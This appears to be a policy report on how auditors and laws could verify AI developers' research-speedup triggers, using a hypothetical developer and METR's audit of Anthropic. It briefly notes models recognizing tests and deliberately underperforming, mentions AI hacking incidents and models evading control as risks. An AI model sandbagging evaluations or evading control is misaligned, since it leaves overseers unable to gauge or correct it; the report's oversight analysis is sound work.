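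Auditors need access to the same model that the staff use. Otherwise Larkfield could give them a weaker model, or a version that refuses half the tasks. An auditor can check this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's files that change if anyone alters the files. The public also needs to know that the access continues. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR offered companies in its pilot a silent exit option. That was a sensible way to persuade companies to try something new, but with a trigger, a company could use a silent exit to leave just after a bad result.

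Details of how the developer elicits the model's abilities help protect against tests that understate those abilities, whether because the tools are poor or because the model fails on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) notes that recent models have recognized tests and said so, and that the EU's code of practice requires elicitation methods that minimize the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. The developer's own scores are the most useful detail. If Larkfield's staff get the model to pass 60% of a set of tasks and the auditor gets 35%, something is wrong with the auditor's setup. Competitors could copy a good setup, so only the auditor should receive the full details.

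Computing power is expensive enough that the developer will probably have to supply it. Suppose one attempt at a long research task costs $2,000 at the settings Larkfield's researchers use. Six attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $480,000, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire short audit. An auditor on a tight budget would have to cut the attempts short, and the model would look weaker than it is. Reporting scores at several budgets would reveal this problem. If the model passes 25% of the tasks at $20 an attempt, 30% at $200 and 35% at $2,000, its score is still rising with budget, so 35% is a minimum estimate of what it can do.

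The verdict rule matters most, because it decides whether an uncertain result fires the trigger. Suppose Larkfield's trigger is the ability to complete half of all tasks of some kind, and the model passes 14 of 40 sampled tasks. That is 35%, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 22% to just over 50%. It would take 27 passes to fire the trigger if the auditor must show that the rate is above half, but 14 are enough if the trigger fires unless the auditor has ruled out such a rate.

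The choice of rule also affects how big a test Larkfield will want. Under the lenient rule, Larkfield would prefer a tiny test, since its model could pass eight tasks out of ten without firing the trigger. Under the strict rule, two passes out of ten would fire it, so Larkfield has good reason to pay for a bigger test. This alone makes the strict rule better. Larkfield can publish the rule while the auditor keeps the tasks secret, so nobody can train a model on them.

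### What a usage-based trigger needs

Here the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and more of it is sensitive:

| Item | What the public gets | What the auditor gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric and baseline | All of it | The same | Before the trigger takes effect; changes six months ahead |
| Scores and dates for all internal models | The pace of progress, as a range | Every score, and the date staff got each model | Quarterly |
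| Compute and staffing | Growth since the baseline year, as a range | Monthly figures by type of work (a regulator gets totals) | Quarterly |
| Staff surveys | Questions, sampling method and spread of answers | Individual answers, without names | Every six months |
| Attribution method | The method, and AI's share as a range | All the inputs | Method in advance; results quarterly |

Larkfield's baseline is 12 index points a year, so a trigger set at twice the baseline fires at 24. If the company could decide afterward that 15 was a fairer baseline, the trigger would move to 30, and a measured pace of 26 would no longer meet it. Fixing the baseline in advance prevents this. The metric will still have to change as models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure, but Larkfield can run its older models on any new benchmarks and report the pace on both the old and new versions of the metric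 for a year.

The list of models must be complete. Leaving out a strong model, or recording it months after staff began using it, flattens the line. Compute records help catch omissions. If the listed models account for 70% of the computing power Larkfield used for training, the auditor can ask what the other 30% was used for.

The auditor also needs compute and staffing records to separate AI's effect on research speed from other causes, so a developer that wants to avoid a trigger has a reason to distort them. It could relabel chips that serve customers as research chips, which would overstate the growth in its research compute and make more of the speedup appear to come from added chips. To check for this, the auditor can compare the reported totals with the company's financial accounts and the logs of what the chips were running.

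The simplest protection for surveys is to have the auditor send out the questions and collect the answers. The auditor can then choose the sample, decide whom to question again, and follow up on surprising answers in both directions, which Anthropic did not do in February. If outside groups write the questions, as Chan and colleagues suggest, several companies could use the same ones. Chan and colleagues also cite individual privacy as a reason to restrict some metrics. With 16 respondents, for instance, a breakdown by team could identify people.

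Attribution is the item most open to dispute later. No disclosure will show whether METR's 80% or Tadepalli's lower figure is the better estimate of AI's share at Anthropic, but a developer can state in its method that it will calculate AI's share both ways and apply the trigger to the higher result.

Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from measuring at all. In a June 2025 proposal, summarized in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges that such rules might lead developers to avoid discovering risks. A default rule can reduce this incentive. If Larkfield fails to deliver a quarter's records, its trigger counts as met until it does.

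### Would the data help rivals?

Anthropic has made the case for confidentiality most directly in a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, told the committee on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted assessment. White repeated that the omitted information could speed up other developers' work. White also accepted that omitting it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

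The objection is much stronger for some items than for others. A competitor gains almost nothing from knowing when Larkfield's staff got a new model, how many tasks it passed or what the verdict rule is. Anthropic even let METR publish an estimate of its overall pace. The valuable secrets are which methods produced the gains, what is holding research back and how chips are allocated. Checking a usage-based trigger requires disclosing some of these, while checking a capability-based trigger mostly doesn't, apart from elicitation techniques.

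Cotra sees an advantage in rivals reading each other's evidence. Companies already study one another's public documents to learn about practical problems such as how to monitor models, and sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. The argument is persuasive for safety practices, which ought to spread. It is weakest for the evidence that attribution depends on. If Larkfield published an account of how it doubled the efficiency of its algorithms, for example, the speedup would spread to its rivals too.

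A more radical answer is to disclose everything. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together. Roughly, all AI researchers could see anything that one of them could see, and anyone could run any experiment. If someone found a dangerous way to speed up research, the others would notice and could agree to ban it. The confidentiality objection is much weaker under such a deal. Without one, a company that opened its records would be giving its methods away.

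More modest answers are available now, such as showing the records only to auditors who are bound to secrecy. METR (2026) says it sorts such material into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers who work on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model produces. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even when both speakers know which model it is. METR also warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because listeners could work out by elimination what they do have access to.

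These precautions are serious, but an auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Secrecy also restricts what an auditor can say. METR tells its staff not to make sweeping statements about AI developers, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, except in official communications. If Larkfield's chief executive understates the company's pace in an interview, an auditor who knows better may have to keep quiet until the next report. An auditor that depends on the company's goodwill may hold back even then. To its credit, METR disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report that it had been fairly selective about which redactions to contest, and that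 it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. But for any trigger, the auditor should be able to publish at least one sentence that the company can't edit, stating whether the trigger was met, not met, or too close to call.

Published ranges would let outsiders do some of the checking. Suppose Larkfield announces that its algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as in the baseline year and that it has two to three times the computing power for experiments. Under Redwood Research's formula, the extra computing power accounts for a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 in that speedup, so research labor, human and AI combined, must have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 3. That estimate is precise enough for outsiders to dispute, and the published ranges don't reveal what any of the experiments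 were.

The ranges need sensible boundaries. If one runs from 1.5 to 2, readers can't tell a company at 1.97 from one at 1.5, and they are no better off than readers of Anthropic's public report in August. With a range of 1.75 to 2.25 for the company at 1.97, they can see that the decision was close.

Publishing detailed records after a delay helps outsiders judge the auditor, but it comes too late for the public to object to a bad verdict on a trigger. A developer might be willing to publish after six months, since secrets go out of date quickly when research moves fast. At double the usual pace, however, the developer has by then made a year's worth of ordinary progress. The records would still show how well the auditor had reasoned. If METR had to publish the evidence for its 80% estimate next May, other researchers could check its reasoning, and METR would know in advance that they were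 going to look.

A company could also file its records only with a regulator. A regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing them and compare several companies, which a METR team that depends on invitations can't do. The public would still have to trust someone, though, and the regulator would need staff who could spot a bad baseline. White's letter also suggests that companies won't volunteer the most sensitive material just because an official body asks. (A parliamentary committee isn't a regulator with secure premises, so Anthropic might have answered one differently.)

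These answers work better together. Larkfield can publish the rule, the verdict and the ranges immediately, show the auditor everything, file compute totals with a regulator, and release more detail after six months. This mainly keeps secret which methods produced which gains, and Anthropic's objection seems right on that point.

### Choosing a trigger

A capability-based trigger requires the developer to disclose much less, and an evaluator can test it before research speeds up. But it may fire when research hasn't sped up, because the model is idle or chips are scarce. How much that matters depends on the safeguard. An unnecessary risk report takes a few weeks of staff time, while unnecessary protection against state-backed attackers could make a company fall behind its competitors. After one such false alarm, its leaders would want a higher threshold.

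A usage-based trigger is closer to the danger than a capability-based one, and a company can avoid setting it off by slowing down, which is what the trigger is for. But it depends on the developer's records and reacts late. Suppose Larkfield's pace doubles on January 1 and the trigger uses the average pace over the past twelve months. By July 1 that average is only 1.5 times the baseline, and it doesn't reach twice the baseline until the following January.

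Larkfield could shorten the window to six months, but random errors in the scores would affect the measured pace more. If the gain between two scores is accurate to within about two index points, the measured pace is accurate to within 0.18 times the baseline pace over twelve months, but only to within 0.35 times over six. With a twofold trigger, if the six-month reading were 1.7 times the baseline, the true pace could still have reached the trigger.

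A mixed trigger fires if either test is met, so it misses fewer real accelerations than either test alone, but it also gives more false alarms. If the tests' errors are unrelated and each has a 30% chance of missing a real acceleration, both will miss it only 9% of the time. Under the same assumption, if each test gives a false alarm in 10% of years, the mixed trigger will give one in 19% of years.

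The more serious problem is that someone has to decide which test to trust when their results differ, and a company under pressure will be tempted to choose the convenient one. Larkfield can avoid much of this by attaching different duties to each test, so that neither result has to overrule the other. If the model can do the research, thieves could use it for that, so the capability test should lead to tighter security. If research is speeding up, safety work and oversight may be falling behind, so the usage test should lead to outside review and, if necessary, a slower pace.

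### A mixed trigger over one year

In Larkfield's trigger, the capability test is met unless the auditor can rule out that the strongest internal model completes half of a certain class of research tasks. With 40 tasks, the auditor can rule this out if the model passes 13 or fewer. The usage test is met if the auditor can't rule out that the pace over the past six months was double the baseline of 12 points a year, and if AI accounts for at least half of the acceleration by either order of counting. Larkfield may declare either test met at any time, including on the basis of its own forecasts, but only the auditor may declare one not met.

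This keeps the useful part of Anthropic's word "expect", but nobody has to verify what Larkfield's managers don't expect.

| Date | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | A new model enters internal use and passes 12 of 40 tasks | Capability test not met |
| April 1 | Six-month gain of 7 points, 1.17 times the baseline pace | Usage test not met |
| May | A stronger model passes 17 of 40 tasks | Capability test met; security tightens |
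| July 1 | Six-month gain of 9 points, 1.5 times the baseline pace | Usage test not met |
| October 1 | Six-month gain of 12.5 points, 2.08 times the baseline pace | A doubling is possible; the auditor examines the cause |

In January and May, the auditor hears about each model within three working days and has three weeks to test it. The public learns the verdict ten days later. Larkfield delivers its quarterly records three weeks after the quarter ends, and the auditor then has three weeks to publish a verdict and ranges, so the October decision arrives in mid-November.

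The auditor estimates from the compute and staffing records that Larkfield would have reached 1.4 times the baseline pace without AI. AI accounts for 63% of the acceleration (0.68 out of 1.08) if the auditor counts it after the other causes, and 45% if the auditor counts it before them. The usage test is met because the higher figure is above half.

The result isn't robust. If the auditor had put the pace without AI at 1.6, AI's share would have been at most 44%, and the test would not have been met. If Larkfield had chosen a twelve-month window, the pace would have been about 1.6 times the baseline, and the auditor would never have looked into the cause. Full disclosure to an auditor doesn't remove these judgments, but it does mean that Larkfield chose the window in public, before it knew which choice would suit it, and that readers can see how much the result depends on the auditor's estimate.

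The workload looks manageable. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, so four such studies a year at each of four developers would require about eight full-time people. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Finding people with the right skills and no ties to the companies may be harder than paying them.

The schedule also doesn't stop a developer from taking back the authority it has granted, a problem Gyges raised about METR. Larkfield could cancel the arrangement in September, when its own records already show where October's figure is heading. A promise to give six months' public notice before any cancellation would at least make a sudden exit conspicuous. But if Larkfield broke that promise, the auditor could get the October records only if a contract or a law required the company to hand them over.

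## What must developers disclose under current laws and agreements?

No law now in force would have required Larkfield to disclose its October records. Several laws and agreements require or encourage AI developers to disclose information about their most advanced models, mostly about what the models can do. None specifically requires a developer to report how fast its research is progressing.

### California's SB 53

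California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The idea behind the law, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims.

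California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This wording suits a capability-based trigger. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Faster research could make all of these more likely, but it isn't one of them, so a developer can comply without a research-automation trigger.

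A developer can also keep its trigger in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its trigger in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card with this information is enough. The summaries can include evidence on potential speedup if the developer tested for it. But the duty begins only when the developer makes the model available to someone outside the company. Larkfield doesn't have to publish these summaries for a model that only its staff use, even if that model is speeding up their research.

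The duty most relevant to a usage-based trigger covers a developer's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. If Larkfield's assessment discussed how much AI was speeding up research, the state would learn something about realized speedup. But Larkfield largely decides what the assessment covers, and the office gets a summary instead of the data.

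The final law makes these summaries confidential and exempts them from public-records requests. The office's annual public report covers only safety incidents. Amendments had already taken the internal-use assessments out of the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Under California's AI safety law, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a research-automation trigger firing doesn't count as one. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm results. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover this year's hack by OpenAI's models, so it certainly doesn't require developers to report that their research has sped up.

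### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. This ban could matter more than the reporting duties, because it lets the state punish a developer for a false verdict. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover Anthropic's public statement in August, since the company's private estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The exemption wouldn't protect a developer that had measured a threefold speedup and announced a 1.5-fold one, although a court would still have to decide whether the statement concerned catastrophic risk or the legally required framework.

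Someone would have to discover a violation before California could penalize it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. The Assembly analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for the companies concerned.

The people most likely to notice a false figure work at the company. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, in part by dropping contractors.

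At Larkfield, the engineer who divides chips between teams might be the first to see that the reported compute figures are wrong. That engineer probably isn't responsible for safety incidents, so SB 53's protection wouldn't apply. California's general whistleblower law might apply, because it protects employees who report violations of state law. But it may not protect an engineer who reveals only that research has doubled in speed, because that is legal.

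Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under SB 53. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator would know that something was missing and could ask for it. This rule wouldn't have covered METR's November assessment, which SB 53 did not require and which METR published itself.

California's law mentions "external verifiability" only for deciding which models and developers it covers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to those definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, taking into account whether outsiders can check who falls under them. Developers don't have to consider whether outsiders can check their own thresholds.

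### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also enacted a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. More officials will therefore receive information about the models, but it won't normally include the pace of a developer's research.

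### The EU AI Act

The EU relies more on reporting to a regulator than on publication. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this level, so the Commission can hear about a model while it's still in training.

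A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the European market. The report covers the developer's safety measures, its evaluations and their results. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code also requires outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched properly and can't find a qualified one.

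The code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible source of loss of control, so these reports should contain some evidence on potential speedup. The code's elicitation rules, which Apollo Research pointed out, should strengthen that evidence. But a developer can comply without calculating how much its own research has sped up.

Under the Act's original timetable, the AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The office can request further information it needs to assess compliance and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or for giving misleading answers. The power to request information is probably the most useful instrument in force for checking a usage-based trigger, since the office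 could ask for dated scores and compute records.

However, a request must relate to the developer's duties under the Act or to a systemic risk, and the Act doesn't limit the speed of research. It also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so if Larkfield let only its own researchers use a model, it could argue that the model fell outside the Act. Because the office must protect trade secrets, European officials could know that a trigger had fired but not be free to publish the evidence.

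### Voluntary agreements in Washington

The US government relies mostly on agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 it announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the evaluations (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The center could use them to measure how much a model might speed up AI research. But a test shortly before release may come months after the developer's own researchers began using the model.

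On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they do, and a board committee receives the reports.

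The external auditor's task is poorly suited to checking either kind of trigger. An auditor could find that Larkfield has an excellent system for tracking its research speed without telling the public that speed. But the accord gives the auditor a reason to look at the tracking system, and an auditor who found a bad baseline might report it to the board.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. The accord leaves open the possibility of future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

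When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access two weeks later, it mentioned the accord along with its own earlier promise of stronger outside assessment, so the pledge may have had some effect. But companies can interpret it very differently. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled system for funding them. A signatory could say it had kept the pledge whether it showed its evaluator every internal score or only a description of its controls.

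### What a stock market listing adds

Securities law put the status of Anthropic's trigger on the public record, even though that law has nothing to do with AI safety. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 with nearly 100 pages of risk factors, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

American law requires companies to publish certain documents, including a prospectus before a public share sale and quarterly and annual reports afterward, but not to announce every important fact as soon as it happens. These documents must contain specified information and any other material facts needed to keep them from misleading investors. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A safety trigger could be material if it might delay a product or impose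 large costs.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something "may" happen when it already has. Anthropic's filing had warned that the company might soon meet its threshold. Once Anthropic decided that it had, leaving the warning unchanged would have been legally risky. It amended the filing, though not necessarily for that reason, and the public learned that the company considered its threshold met.

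Investors didn't get the evidence, because a prospectus doesn't have to include model scores or a breakdown of AI's contribution to research. Anthropic also based its declaration on what it expected, which is largely a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can challenge an opinion in a registration statement if the company left out facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission made the statement misleading. But they would have to sue, and they normally can't get internal documents until the case survives a motion to dismiss, which is far too slow for checking a trigger.

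Other developers may never have to make such a disclosure. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, and Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a research threshold may not be material to their investors.

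### What a subpoena could reach

Kelsey Piper proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the evidence itself. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want the full METR report and everything else the company and Amodei know and really think about the subject. A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony on any matter Congress could legislate on, which clearly includes AI research.

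The committee would know what to ask for, because METR has listed the kinds of data it saw. The committee could also demand the private version of the August risk report, question staff under oath, or subpoena METR. Anthropic's forecasts would be especially useful, since its declaration is based on them and no other instrument clearly requires the company to disclose them.

Trade secrecy would be a weaker defense against Congress than it was against the British committee that asked for the unredacted assessment, because Congress generally decides for itself whether to accept that defense. A committee could read the documents in private, but the Constitution protects members who reveal such material in the course of legislative business, so Anthropic would have to rely on their discretion to keep it from rivals. If the company refused, the committee might have to go to court or ask the Justice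 Department to prosecute for contempt, and research could advance considerably in the meantime.

A subpoena can only produce existing records, so a committee that obtained every file would still have to choose between METR's and Tadepalli's estimates of AI's share. The records would also cover one company at one time, while a usage-based trigger needs regular measurements.

### Proposals in California and Britain

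California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027. If a company audited under SB 813 is later sued over harm from its AI, it can use the audit as evidence, though not as conclusive proof. AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors, starting in 2029.

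State officials now want to go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents their recommendations, which include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and transparency into automated AI research. The testing would help check capability-based triggers before release, and the transparency might produce evidence on realized speedup. The recommendations would also give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement.

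The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. That is close to full automation, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace doubled while its models were still well short of that. So a cap based on this definition might not apply until long after a trigger set at a doubling of pace had fired. Lorica raises the same problem for regulation in general, asking what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

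Enacting the recommendations could take a while. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that moving faster would require something like a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. A Justice Department task force is also targeting the state's AI laws.

Britain's proposal is even less developed. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is a plan for negotiations, so it doesn't yet require any developer to disclose anything.

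### What reaches whom

| Instrument | What is disclosed | To whom | How soon | Trigger it helps to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Thresholds and safety practices | Public | Material changes within 30 days | Capability-based, if the framework includes one |
| SB 53, transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Public | By release | Mainly capability-based |
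| SB 53, internal use | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Either, if the developer covers it |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Public and New York's oversight office | Incidents within 72 hours | Mainly capability-based |
| EU code, model report | Evaluations, results and safety measures | AI Office | By release, with regular updates | Capability-based |
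| EU AI Act, information request | Information needed to assess compliance | AI Office | By the deadline in the request | Either |
| Federal testing agreements | The model itself | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Before release | Capability-based |
| White House Accord | Evidence on whether controls work | External auditor and board committee | Left to the company | Neither directly |
| Securities law | Material facts, possibly including a trigger's status | Public | In the prospectus and periodic reports | Either, but without the evidence |
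| Congressional subpoena, proposed | Documents and testimony | A committee | By a date the committee sets | Either |

Suppose Larkfield is a private company in San Francisco that sells its models in Europe. In January, its researchers start using a new model. The European Commission may already know that the model exists, but no outsider has to test it yet. In May, the researchers get a stronger model. It would reach the mixed trigger's capability threshold, but current law doesn't require Larkfield to run that test. If Larkfield sells the model in August, the AI Office gets a report and the public gets summaries. In October, the company's records show that the pace may have doubled. Larkfield might mention this in its next confidential summary to California, or decide that the doubling isn't a catastrophic risk and leave it out.

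Most disclosure deadlines depend on a model's release, but the research speedup begins with internal use. The public tends to get conclusions without the supporting evidence, and officials who could get that evidence mostly have to keep it confidential. No law or agreement sets a measure of progress or a baseline in advance, so even the AI Office would have to choose both after seeing the data.

Current laws are also much better at recording that a trigger has fired than at testing a claim that it hasn't. Anthropic's declaration went into a public filing. If Larkfield's managers conclude that their trigger hasn't fired, they don't have to file anything with investors, and no outsider has to confirm the conclusion.

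California could close part of this gap by requiring the quarterly summaries to include the date each model entered internal use, the pace of progress against a fixed baseline, and the developer's estimate of AI's share. The existing confidentiality rules would keep these figures from competitors, which would greatly weaken Anthropic's main objection to publishing them.
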